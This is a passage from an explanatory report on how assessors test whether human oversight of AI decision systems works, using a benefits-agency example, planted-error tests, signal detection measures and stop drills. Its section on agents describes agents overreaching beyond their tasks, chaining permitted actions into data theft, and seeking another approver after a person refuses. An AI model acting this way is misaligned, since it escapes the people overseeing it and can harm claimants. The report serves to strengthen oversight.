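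*Just AI Governance* also warns that people may not appeal because they don't know how or because they fear the consequences. The assessor can test the first explanation by asking people unfamiliar with the agency to find and complete the appeal form. Fear is harder to detect, but a charity that advises claimants may know about it.

Some of these checks could soon have legal deadlines. Staney reports that Colorado's rules will give employers 45 days to complete a human review of a rejection if the candidate asks for one, and that AI "may not assist" in that review. An assessor could check the deadline by comparing two dates, but to check whether AI assisted, they would have to find out what the reviewer had open on the screen.

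### Watching and interviewing overseers

By this stage the assessor has a list of puzzling files, which makes interviews far more useful. A caseworker asked whether they review cases carefully will probably say yes. The assessor can learn more by showing them a wrongful suspension they confirmed in 20 seconds and asking what happened. The caseworker may have already read the claimant's file in another program.

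*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out oversight principles that translate easily into interview questions. An interviewer could ask whether the caseworker knows they may override the system, whether doing so would hurt their career if their manager judges them on cases completed, and whether they could see how confident the system was, and its limits, when they made the decision.

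*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) provides a fuller interview protocol, with separate questions for leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people. The assessor compares their answers with data, code and documents. The researchers tried the protocol on a private firm's document-tagging tool, where they interviewed four people, and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, where they interviewed seven, including three who used the tool's output.

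The pilots suggest that interviews are a promising way to find problems, but they provide little evidence about live oversight, because the firm had already retired its tool and the agency was still testing its own. Neither pilot included people from the affected communities, even though the protocol provides for them.

Observation shows how people do the work, including interruptions and informal shortcuts, but people are usually more careful when someone is sitting next to them. The assessor can check for this by comparing review times during the visit with those from an ordinary week. If the median review time rises from 40 seconds to five minutes, the visit mainly shows what the caseworkers can do when they have a reason to be careful.

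### What each record shows and hides

Every kind of record has blind spots, even when nobody has altered it. The table lists the main ones for the benefits agency.

| Record | What it can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Who confirmed or reversed each recommendation, and when | Whether they read the file, and what information they had |
| Review times | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the file | Whether a caseworker was paying attention, or had read the file elsewhere |
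| Overrides and reasons | Where caseworkers disagree with the system, and whether they copy the same reason into every case | Whether they were right, and disagreements they kept to themselves |
| Staffing | Whether there were enough hours for proper reviews | How caseworkers used those hours |
| Complaints | Problems that nobody at the agency had thought to look for | Harm to people who are afraid to complain or don't know what went wrong |
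| Incident reports | Failures that staff noticed, and how the agency responded | Failures that nobody noticed or wanted to report |

Staffing records can disprove a claim that every case was properly reviewed, without anyone opening a case file. Suppose the agency had six caseworkers during the quarter, each with one hour a day for reviews over 60 working days. That makes 360 hours, or about 130 seconds for each of the 10,000 cases. If a proper review takes six minutes, the caseworkers could have properly reviewed at most 3,600 of them.

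If the agency objects that many cases are obvious and need less than six minutes, the assessor can test that too. If 3,000 cases need the full six minutes, they take 300 of the 360 hours, and the remaining 7,000 cases get about 31 seconds each. The agency would have to show that a caseworker can safely decide most cases in half a minute. The six-minute figure should come from timing competent reviewers on real files, since the agency has an interest in a low estimate.

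The calculation can show that caseworkers had too little time for each case, but not that they spent enough time on it. If the agency had 1,000 hours available, caseworkers could have spent six minutes on every case, but they might have spent that time on other work.

### Agents that take many small actions

If the agency replaced its system with an AI agent that looks up wages, writes to employers, drafts letters and schedules suspensions, a single claim might involve 40 actions. The assessor would then have to decide what counts as a decision.

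The assessor should sample whole tasks and reconstruct what the agent did from start to finish, because a single action may not show that it is part of something harmful. *Article 14 at runtime*, another thread on the Commission's website, gives the example of an agent that is permitted to read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless, but together they could be a theft of data. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the same point about approvals, where the action itself may not contain the information a person needs to judge it.

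The population also has to include actions that no person saw. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of its coding agent had created a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In August, Anthropic began making an automated classifier the default reviewer for many customers. A log of human approvals would now leave out much of what the agent does, so an assessor who wants to know whether harmful actions got through has to start from a log of actions.

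Approvals that do appear in the log are hard to interpret. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. This suggests that people pay more attention when they can see the whole task, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. Attention can also fade. In an Anthropic experiment, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An assessor should therefore note how many requests a person had already answered, and include some requests from late in the day.

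In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for when an agent had to ask for permission. Under these rules, the agents took 148 actions that went beyond the task, and users had approved 133 of them. An organisation with the same logs could truthfully report that a person authorised 90% of its agents' overreach.

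Sometimes the person never had a fair chance to object. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but the script can contain almost anything. In 80 reports, including a few of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking. Because all 290 reports describe failures, they help explain failures but cannot show how common they are. For the benefits agency, the lesson is to keep a copy of the request as the caseworker saw it.

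Bundled approvals create a similar problem. If the agent presents 40 suspensions on one screen and the caseworker clicks "approve all" after two minutes, the log may show 40 human decisions, even though the caseworker spent an average of three seconds on each. The assessor should count this as one approval and check whether the caseworker could have opened individual cases and removed some of them.

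### Whether the action was still reversible

An override is useful only if it comes in time. Suppose the agent sends the day's suspensions to the bank at 16:30, and a caseworker rejects one of them at 16:50. The agency may count the logged override as a success, but the claimant's rent payment still bounces the next morning.

The assessor therefore needs to know when the person first saw the action, when they responded, and when the agency could no longer undo it. The last time is often missing from the log, and it may depend on the claimant's circumstances as much as on the software. The agency can restore a payment in a week, but that is too late for someone whose landlord has already evicted them.

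For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its systems, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human review matters most for these actions, but a random sample of 59 actions would have about a 62% chance of including none. The assessor should select them separately, as with the claimants at risk of losing their homes.

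Better records would make this easier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that permission requests should show whether the user could recover from the action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions as a form of oversight that goes beyond a simple yes or no. If the agency's agent flagged irreversible actions, its log would contain the flag the caseworker saw, and the assessor could check whether the flag was accurate.

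Assessors also need to follow up on refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a person denies permission. If a caseworker stops an agent from suspending a payment, the agent might ask an employer for new wage data and propose the suspension again to one of the caseworker's colleagues. The first refusal would look like effective oversight unless the assessor followed the case to its end.

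### Limits on collecting records about people

A complete record of oversight would be very intrusive because it would contain claimants' health and family details and a second-by-second account of each caseworker's day. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for their purpose, so the possibility that an assessor might later want the data is a poor justification for recording everything.

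The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, and the European Commission's text of Article 26 names data protection law as a possible exception. An agency could reduce the conflict between keeping records for an assessment and deleting personal data by letting the assessor draw a sample every month. The agency would keep the sampled files until the assessment ended and delete the rest on the normal schedule.

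Caseworkers' rights may also limit which records an assessor can use. The AI Act allows EU countries to keep or introduce laws that protect workers more strongly, and to encourage collective agreements that do so, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. An assessor might therefore be able to use individual review times in one country but only team averages in another. One contributor to the thread on human approval expects organisations to use AI to record the context of each decision automatically. If the agency did this to check the oversight of one high-risk system, it could end up with a second, because the Act's Annex III also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers.

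Monitoring staff can also make the records unreliable. If managers rank caseworkers by review time, caseworkers will learn to leave files open while they do something else. The assessor's data should therefore not be used in performance appraisals, and codes should replace names. In a team of six, a manager could probably still identify someone from their shifts, so only the assessor should see individual results.

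Team averages can hide a caseworker who approves everything in two seconds if their five colleagues are careful. The assessor should analyse each person's decisions but report results for the team. Before the work starts, the agency and staff representatives should agree on what happens if someone's reviews are putting claimants at risk.

Participants in *Article 14 at runtime* disagree about how much to record. Remy Wehrung compares checking every action to regulating banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes a tool for recording agents' actions, replies that banks already use software to score every transaction and send only a small fraction to people. The benefits agency could similarly keep a short log entry for every case and a full copy of the screen only for high-stakes cases and a random sample. The software would have to choose the random cases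 without showing caseworkers which ones it was recording, but the agency should tell them in advance that it records some cases this way.

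## Testing overseers with planted errors and stop drills

Even a complete log omits errors that nobody noticed. Repeat reviews can uncover some of these errors, but 300 repeat reviews from the benefits agency's ordinary quarter showed only that caseworkers had caught somewhere between 15% and 63% of the wrong recommendations.

In a planted-error test, the assessor places known wrong outputs among sound ones and counts how many the overseers catch. Because the assessor knows how many errors were planted, they can also count the misses. Drills test other mechanisms in a similar way. The assessor creates a known problem and checks whether staff stop the system or pass the problem to someone who can deal with it. The EDPS (2025) describes effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and a test is one of the few ways to measure that impact.

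### Checklists and empirical tests

A checklist is cheaper than a test, but ineffective oversight can still pass a checklist. The table lists three sample checklist items from Langer and colleagues, along with what a test at the agency could show.

| Checklist item | Evidence that might satisfy an auditor | What a test could add |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers know that people tend to trust AI too much | An attendance list from a training course | Whether they reverse wrong recommendations |
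| Training covers the system's capacities and limits | Course materials | Whether they catch errors caused by a known weakness |
| There is a stop button | A demonstration | Whether someone presses it in time, and what happens to work in progress |

The AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial would have passed the first two items, but planted errors still lowered their scores. A longer checklist might not help. Langer and colleagues point out that the possible items are endless, from the skills an overseer needs to the longest time anyone should spend on oversight.

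A single empirical test may not be enough either. The agency might need several experiments to learn which style of explanation helps caseworkers most.

Langer and colleagues suggest testing only where a checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. An agency with good training records and a working stop button would pass the checklist and never be tested, even if its caseworkers missed many errors. It seems better to use the checklist to find obvious failures cheaply, and to test the mechanisms whose failure would do the most harm even if they pass the checklist.

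### Measuring hits and false alarms

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is an error in the AI's output. An overseer's objection to a wrong output is a hit, accepting a wrong output is a miss, and objecting to a correct one is a false alarm.

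The theory separates two reasons overseers differ. Sensitivity is how well they can tell wrong outputs from sound ones. Response bias is how readily they object when something looks wrong. Two caseworkers with equal sensitivity can have very different hit rates if one objects at the slightest doubt and the other only when certain.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) explains the usual model of detection. Each case gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, and the overseer objects when that evidence exceeds their threshold. Wrong outputs produce more evidence on average, but the bell curves of evidence for correct and wrong outputs overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

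Let H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, and let z convert a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and is zero for an overseer who cannot tell wrong outputs from sound ones. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the overseer needs fairly strong evidence before objecting.

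Suppose the agency's caseworkers review 200 test cases, 40 of which contain planted errors. They object to 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations and 16 of the 160 sound ones.

H = 28/40 = 0.70, so z(H) = 0.524

F = 16/160 = 0.10, so z(F) = −1.282

d′ = 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81

c = −½ × (0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.82 for the hit rate and from about 0.06 to 0.16 for the false-alarm rate. The agency's criteria were that caseworkers reverse at least 80% of wrong recommendations and no more than 5% of correct ones. The agency can conclude that its caseworkers tell wrong recommendations from correct ones much better than chance, and that on cases like these they reverse too many correct ones. It can't conclude that they miss the 80% target, because 80% is inside the interval. It would need more planted errors to determine whether they meet that target.

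The agency should not report overall accuracy instead. The caseworkers judged 172 of the 200 cases correctly, or 86%, but a caseworker who confirmed everything without reading it would have scored 80%. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, describe a similar problem in tests where job candidates may use AI. They recommend estimating a question's "AI floor", the success rate of a candidate who just submits the AI's answer, before using the question.

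Separating d′ from c also shows what kind of remedy could work. With the same sensitivity, the caseworkers could catch 80% of the errors by objecting more readily, but they would also object to about 17% of the sound cases. If they objected to only 5% of the sound cases, they would catch just 56% of the errors. Catching 80% of the errors while objecting to only 5% of the sound cases takes a d′ of about 2.49. Telling caseworkers to be stricter, or more careful about reversals, therefore can't solve the agency's problem. They need something that makes errors easier to recognise, such as better information or more time.

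These predictions assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may be wrong. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 airport security officers inspect X-ray images normally and then with instructions to object more readily. Their d′ fell, although nothing suggests that the officers had become less skilled. The researchers recommend also reporting a measure that allows for unequal curves:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

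Here, s is the width of the curve for sound cases divided by the width of the curve for wrong ones. In a second experiment, with 124 officers, s was about 0.5. If s were also 0.5 for the agency's caseworkers, catching 80% of errors would mean objecting to about 26% of sound cases instead of 17%. Baggage screening is a very different task from checking benefit claims, so the agency should publish the raw counts and let readers apply either measure.

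### Why overseers miss rare errors

The test had errors in 20% of cases, but only 2% of the agency's live recommendations were wrong. This difference matters because people are more likely to miss rare things, a tendency psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Many real tasks involve even rarer targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, whereas standard laboratory searches have a target in half of cases.

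*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets such as weapons in bags. When targets were rarer, people needed far more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell images with a target from those without one did not reliably change. In earlier experiments, rarity alone raised miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40%. The average increase in the evidence people needed may be overstated, since smaller studies tended to report larger increases.

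Experience does not seem to protect people from missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. *When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) found that security professionals fail to detect fake IDs when these are rare. Checking documents is closer to a caseworker's job than searching X-rays is. People also tend to decide sooner that nothing is wrong when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Very short review times in the agency's log could therefore arise partly because the system seldom errs.

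The table compares the planted-error test with the ordinary quarter, in which caseworkers reversed 60 of 200 wrong recommendations and 90 of 9,800 sound ones.

| Measure | Planted-error test | Ordinary quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that were wrong | 20% | 2% |
| Hit rate | 70% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 0.9% |
| d′ | 1.81 | 1.83 |
| c | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| d_a, with s = 0.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 |

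A manager who presented the test's 70% as the live catch rate would be claiming more than twice the true figure. If d′ is the right measure, the caseworkers recognised errors just as well in live work but needed more evidence before they objected. If d_a is right, they also became worse at recognising errors, perhaps because they were tired or rushed. One pair of rates can't show which measure is right. Sterchi and colleagues estimated s by asking officers how confident they were in each decision, and an assessor could do the same with caseworkers.

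A higher threshold in live work is not necessarily a sign of carelessness. If almost every recommendation is sound, most objections based on weak evidence will be mistaken. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and suppose a missed error does k times as much harm as a false alarm. If the curves are equally wide, the threshold that minimises total harm is:

c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d′

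With the figures from the ordinary quarter, the caseworkers' threshold of 1.44 would be best if a wrongful suspension were about 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. If it were five times as bad, the best threshold would be about 1.24, but the caseworkers would still catch only 37% of the errors. They would need greater sensitivity to catch most errors without making many mistaken reversals.

Rarity might also affect caseworkers differently from people searching images. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more when people learned after every case whether they had been right, and few caseworkers get such feedback. They also cite experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people started to put items in it that they would previously have left out. Caseworkers who rarely saw a clear error might similarly start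 to treat borderline recommendations as wrong. The agency should therefore measure the effect among its own staff.

### What airports learned from projected threats

Airports have long planted errors in live work. With threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener then learns whether they caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images on average. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

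If planted threats look fake, screeners may learn to spot the fakes and reach a high hit rate without getting better at finding real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and estimated that 34% of projected threats had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. At the agency, a fictional claimant with no history and a wage of exactly €1,000 would stand out in the same way.

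Planted errors can improve performance as well as measure it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar ones, and the researchers added extra cases that always contained a target. In one experiment, students found 78.9% of the real examples of the letter planted most often, compared with 70.5% without planted cases. But when the researchers planted only one of two letters, students got no better at finding the other. An agency that planted only late wage records might therefore not improve how well caseworkers spot mistaken identities.

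Becker and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to planted cases making targets seem more common, though feedback also helped. This fits Caruso and colleagues' findings. Feedback on planted errors reminds people that errors exist better than feedback on every case, which mostly confirms that nothing was wrong.

This benefit also complicates the assessment, because caseworkers may be more alert in a quarter with planted errors than in one without. The result would then apply only to periods when the agency plants errors. Outsiders can learn little from airports about the size of this effect in live work because, as Becker and colleagues note, performance data from threat image projection are classified.

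### Designing a planted-error test

A simulated test runs in a copy of the agency's software. It is quick, and a wrong decision harms nobody, but caseworkers know they are being tested. In a live test, planted cases arrive in the ordinary queue, so the results are better evidence of how caseworkers normally work.

A live test also makes it easier to keep errors rare. In a simulation with errors in 2% of cases, the agency would need 2,000 cases to include 40 errors. At 20 minutes each, that is about 670 hours of work. If it instead added 40 fictional cases to a quarter's 10,000 recommendations, the share of errors would rise only from 2% to 2.4%, and the extra reviews would take about 13 hours. The assessor could estimate the false-alarm rate by reviewing the real recommendations that caseworkers reversed. However, the agency would wait three months for the result.

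A live test must not put real claimants at risk. If the assessor changed a real claimant's recommendation and the caseworker missed the error, the agency might stop that person's rent money. The planted cases should therefore concern fictional claimants, and the payment software should block any action on them even after a caseworker confirms it. The assessor should check this block with a single case before the test begins. The agency must also ensure that fictional claimants trigger no letters to employers and do not enter official statistics or the data used to retrain the system. It should allow extra staff time so that the test doesn't make real claimants wait longer.

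The agency should tell caseworkers that planted cases will appear during the quarter, but not when or which ones. A secret test might capture more natural behaviour at first, but it would damage trust once staff found out. Immediate feedback is better for training, but an assessor who wants to measure ordinary performance should wait until the test is over to give it.

The planted errors should resemble those the system really makes, including some that are hard to spot. Successful appeals and the provider's list of known weaknesses are useful sources. Two experts should independently confirm that each planted error really is an error and that a caseworker could detect it from the information on the screen. They should check the sound cases just as carefully, because a caseworker who caught an unnoticed error among them would be wrongly scored as raising a false alarm.

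The mix of errors strongly affects the result. Suppose half of the 40 planted errors came from late wage records and half from mistaken identity, and caseworkers caught 18 of the first kind and 10 of the second. Their overall hit rate is 70%. But if 80% of live errors involve mistaken identity, caseworkers with the same skills would catch only 58% of them, before accounting for any effect of rarity. The assessor should report the hit rate for each kind of error separately, and for the most serious errors. Peh and colleagues cite a medical school where many students with high overall marks missed actions essential to patient safety.

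Caseworkers may also have AI help. In about 700 simulated runs, Peh and colleagues found that a current model could still do tasks made harder in many of the familiar ways. The assessor should therefore check whether a chatbot can find the planted errors alone. If caseworkers are allowed to use one at work, they should have it during the test too, but a high score would then be weak evidence of their own understanding.

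For the same reason, the test should use the caseworkers' usual screen. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of words, with or without AI help. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present, although their overall accuracy was no different. Those who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their threshold was no more stable. All the participants were members of the public solving puzzles, so this is weak evidence about professionals. Still, an assessor who tested caseworkers with printed files could get the wrong result.

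Some errors exist only relative to a standard. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a hiring system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who flags this scores a hit if the employer's standard requires at least 80%, but raises a false alarm if it requires only 70%. The employer has to choose the standard before anyone can score the test.

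### Stop and escalation drills

Planted errors test whether overseers catch individual mistakes, but someone also has to notice when the whole system is failing. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) tested this with 48 participants, ranging from final-year medical students to senior doctors. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers lowered its actual accuracy every ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

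The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 mentioned it when asked directly about changes. Half of the participants had to judge each recording before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their results.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest defining success as people and AI together doing better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Participants failed the first standard while the system worked well, and the second once the system deteriorated. To apply the second standard at the agency, an assessor needs some test cases in which caseworkers see no recommendation.

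The experiment covered one isolated task, and a real system would rarely drop to zero. But a slower decline could be harder to notice, so the agency should not rely on individual caseworkers to report it. An escalation drill could test whether anyone else would do so. The assessor would plant the same fault in the queues of three caseworkers and check whether their reports reach the data team and whether the team investigates. Each escalated case should also reach a specialist within the agency's limit of two working days. In the safe end state, the claimant's payment continues until the specialist has decided.

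A stop drill also needs a time limit and a safe end state. The table shows how one might go at the agency, using fictional claimants.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The assessor starts a simulated fault that flags everyone with two jobs |
| 10:40 | A caseworker notices the pattern |
| 10:55 | The caseworker reaches a supervisor |
| 11:05 | The supervisor presses the stop button |
| 11:06 | The system stops making recommendations |
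| 11:30 | The payment software processes 42 suspensions that caseworkers had already confirmed |

The supervisor stopped new recommendations 11 minutes after hearing about the problem, within the agency's 15-minute limit. But the fault had been running for 66 minutes, and 42 fictional claimants still lost their payments. The agency failed to reach a safe state even though the stop button worked. Its criterion should therefore specify when timing starts and what must be true before it ends, for example that no suspension from the faulty batch takes effect without a new review. Some systems can't safely be switched off without a substitute. For example, a patient who depends on an automated insulin pump needs another source of insulin.

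*Keeping an Eye on AI* lists what people need in order to intervene: authority, skill, willingness, an understanding of the situation and, where several people share the work, coordination. The assessor should run some drills when the usual supervisor is away or a payment deadline is close, because a drill on a quiet morning with the most experienced supervisor on duty would test few of these. Willingness is the hardest to test, because a supervisor who suspects a drill risks little by stopping the system. Records of real stops, and of what happened afterwards to the people who ordered them, are better evidence. A few people should know about each drill in advance and be able to end it if a real emergency occurs.

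Drills could also test claims made by AI developers. OpenAI said in November 2026 that a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An outside assessor could issue halt orders to randomly selected jobs at unannounced times, measure the time until the last output, and check that no copy of the job was still running. If 59 halts in a row succeeded, the assessor could report a failure rate below 5%, by the same formula as for case files. These tests would not measure how long staff take to notice a problem and give the order, and a full staff drill would be hard to repeat that many times. After three successful drills at the agency, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%.

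### Cost, realism and consent

The 200-case test would take about 67 hours of caseworkers' time at 20 minutes a case. Having two experts check every case beforehand would add about 133 hours. The total of 200 hours, which excludes designing the test, is roughly 6% of the time the agency needs for a quarter's reviews. That seems reasonable for an agency that can stop thousands of people's income, but it would be too much for a small employer that screens 50 applicants a year.

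Similar organisations could share a bank of test cases, but the cases would lose their value if staff passed the answers around. Peh and colleagues describe how secure testing programmes publish their methods but keep the questions secret. A sector regulator could run such a bank for agencies that use similar systems.

People may also behave differently in a test, but a poor result is still informative because a simulation is usually easier than live work. Errors are more common in a simulation, and nobody has a backlog. If caseworkers miss half of the planted errors under those conditions, they will probably miss at least half of the errors in their live work. A good result in a simulation is much weaker evidence, and the agency should confirm it with a live test.

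Staff may reasonably worry that managers will use the results against them, so individual scores need the same protection as individual review times, agreed with staff representatives before the test. A small test also can't support judgements about individuals. If eight caseworkers each received five planted errors, one who caught four would have a hit rate of 80%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 96%. One who caught all five would have an infinite d′ without a correction. Caruso and colleagues use a common correction that replaces a perfect rate with 1 − 1/(2N), which would count five out of five as 90%.

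Finally, a test result can stop being valid when the model or the team changes. If the provider fixed the problem with late wage records but the updated model started to confuse claimants with similar names, planted errors based on late wage records would test a skill that caseworkers rarely need. The assessor should record the model version and the team tested, and agree with the agency in advance which changes require a new test.

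## How an assessment is scoped, concluded and reported

Before the work begins, the agency and the assessor should also agree on the period, the software version, the criteria and anything else that limits what the report can conclude. Otherwise, the agency can later argue for whichever choices make its caseworkers look best.

### From contract to report

The table follows the benefits agency's assessment from the contract to the conclusion.

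| Item | What the agency and the assessor might agree | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary and version | Version 4.2 of the AI system, the caseworkers' screen, their review and the payment software | The assessor leaves out the payment software and misses reversals that never took effect |
| Period | All suspensions recommended from 1 January to 31 March | The agency picks an unusually quiet quarter |
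| Criteria | The agency's nine claims, fixed before 1 January | The agency lowers a threshold after seeing the results |
| Access | Case files, logs, rosters, payment records and confidential interviews | Managers choose the files or sit in on the interviews |
| Exclusions | Claimants the system should have flagged but didn't | Readers assume that the assessor checked these cases too |
| Findings | Every missed criterion, with the raw counts | The assessor tells managers about a failure but leaves it out of the report |
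| Management's reply | Ten working days to correct factual errors, and a page for a response | The agency uses the time to negotiate softer wording |
| Conclusion | A stated level of assurance and a separate conclusion on each claim | One favourable sentence hides a failed claim |

An assessment that covers only the AI model would be too narrow. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes a standard for AI agents. In its *Response to Consultation*, it told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that assessing the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. AIUC would also include data sources, permissions, human-approval points and the live environment. An assessment of human oversight should also cover the overseers' workload and shifts, since a change in either could affect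 the result even if the software stays the same.

Exclusions can mislead readers even when the report discloses them. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. In the earlier example, caseworkers caught 90% of the errors in "medium risk" cases and 10% of those in "high risk" cases. If the contract excluded high-risk cases, the agency could truthfully advertise a catch rate of 90%. The report should therefore state next to the conclusion how many cases the assessment excluded and why.

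The report should include the agency's reply in full, but the assessor should decide the conclusion. The agency then has to act on the findings. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* calls for a corrective action plan, regular progress reports and a formal record when an organisation puts off a fix and accepts the risk. At the benefits agency, the manager would be accepting a risk to claimants' income rather than their own, so the record should name the manager and give their reasons. As with successful appeals, the agency should also look for everyone affected, including claimants outside the assessor's sample.

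AIUC leaves it to the institution, not the assessor, to decide whether the system may stay in use, though for a public agency a regulator or court may have a say too.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

For limited assurance, the assessor might interview managers, check the rosters, search the logs for suspiciously quick decisions and read 20 files. If nothing looked wrong, the assessor would report finding nothing to suggest that the review had failed. Even if all 20 files were clean, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, or 1,400 of the quarter's 10,000 reviews. For reasonable assurance, the assessor might add several hundred repeat reviews, a planted-error test and a stop drill, and would then state whether the review worked.

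The agency could reasonably accept limited assurance on its bonus rules, because they are written down and a few hours' work can reveal most of what is wrong with them. It should pay for reasonable assurance on its catch rate. An error that a caseworker misses often leaves no trace, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that caseworkers catch errors.

American accountants call a reasonable assurance engagement an "examination" and a limited assurance engagement a "review". The AICPA proposed changes to its rules for both in 2026 but has not finalised them, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*.

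### Four kinds of opinion

Auditors choose between four opinions. A failure is "material" if it is serious enough to matter to the people relying on the report.

| Opinion | When an assessor gives it | Example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material failure | Caseworkers and supervisors met all nine criteria |
| Qualified | A material failure or a gap in the evidence affects only part of the claim | Everything worked, except that nobody on the weekend shift could stop the system |
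| Adverse | Material failures undermine the claim as a whole | Caseworkers missed most of the wrong recommendations |
| No opinion | The assessor can't get enough evidence, and the gap could affect the whole claim | The agency deleted the logs for January and February |

If an assessor gives no opinion, readers should treat that as a warning, especially if the agency is the reason the assessor could not reach one. Otherwise, an agency that expected an adverse opinion would have a reason to lose its records.

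A test can also be inconclusive. Suppose the assessor plants 40 errors and the criterion is a catch rate of at least 80%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the assessor can conclude that caseworkers meet the criterion only if they catch at least 37 errors, and that they miss it only if they catch 27 or fewer. In the earlier test they caught 28, one too many to conclude that they missed the criterion, so the result was inconclusive.

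The contract should state what happens if the result falls between 28 and 36. The agency claims that its review works, so it seems fair for the agency to bear the burden of proof. The assessor could then decline to give an opinion on that claim, or run a second test whose size both sides fixed in advance.

### When a failure is material

Under the IAASB's standard, a failure is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the people relying on the report. This works well when those people also bear the loss. But the ministry that funds the benefits agency might be the only relying party named in the contract, while claimants bear most of the harm.

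Suppose about 130 claimants each wrongly lost €800. The total of roughly €100,000 would be a very small part of the agency's budget, so an auditor who judged materiality by money might ignore it, even though €800 is a month's rent for some of those claimants.

The simplest remedy is to name claimants as relying parties. The assessor would then have to ask which failures could affect a claimant's decisions, such as whether to appeal or seek legal advice. A high error rate for claimants with two jobs would matter to those claimants even if the overall rate were low.

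The contract should also define materiality by how severe the harm is, how hard it is to undo and whether it falls mainly on one group. For example, the agency and the assessor could agree that any wrongful suspension that causes someone to lose their home is material if a caseworker could have caught the error. Less serious errors would become material if caseworkers failed to meet the 80% criterion, either overall or for any group.

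Large agencies may never be able to get a clean opinion under this rule. But a single preventable eviction would normally lead to a qualified opinion, and the assessor could still report that the review worked in other respects. The agency can explain in its reply what it has changed.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

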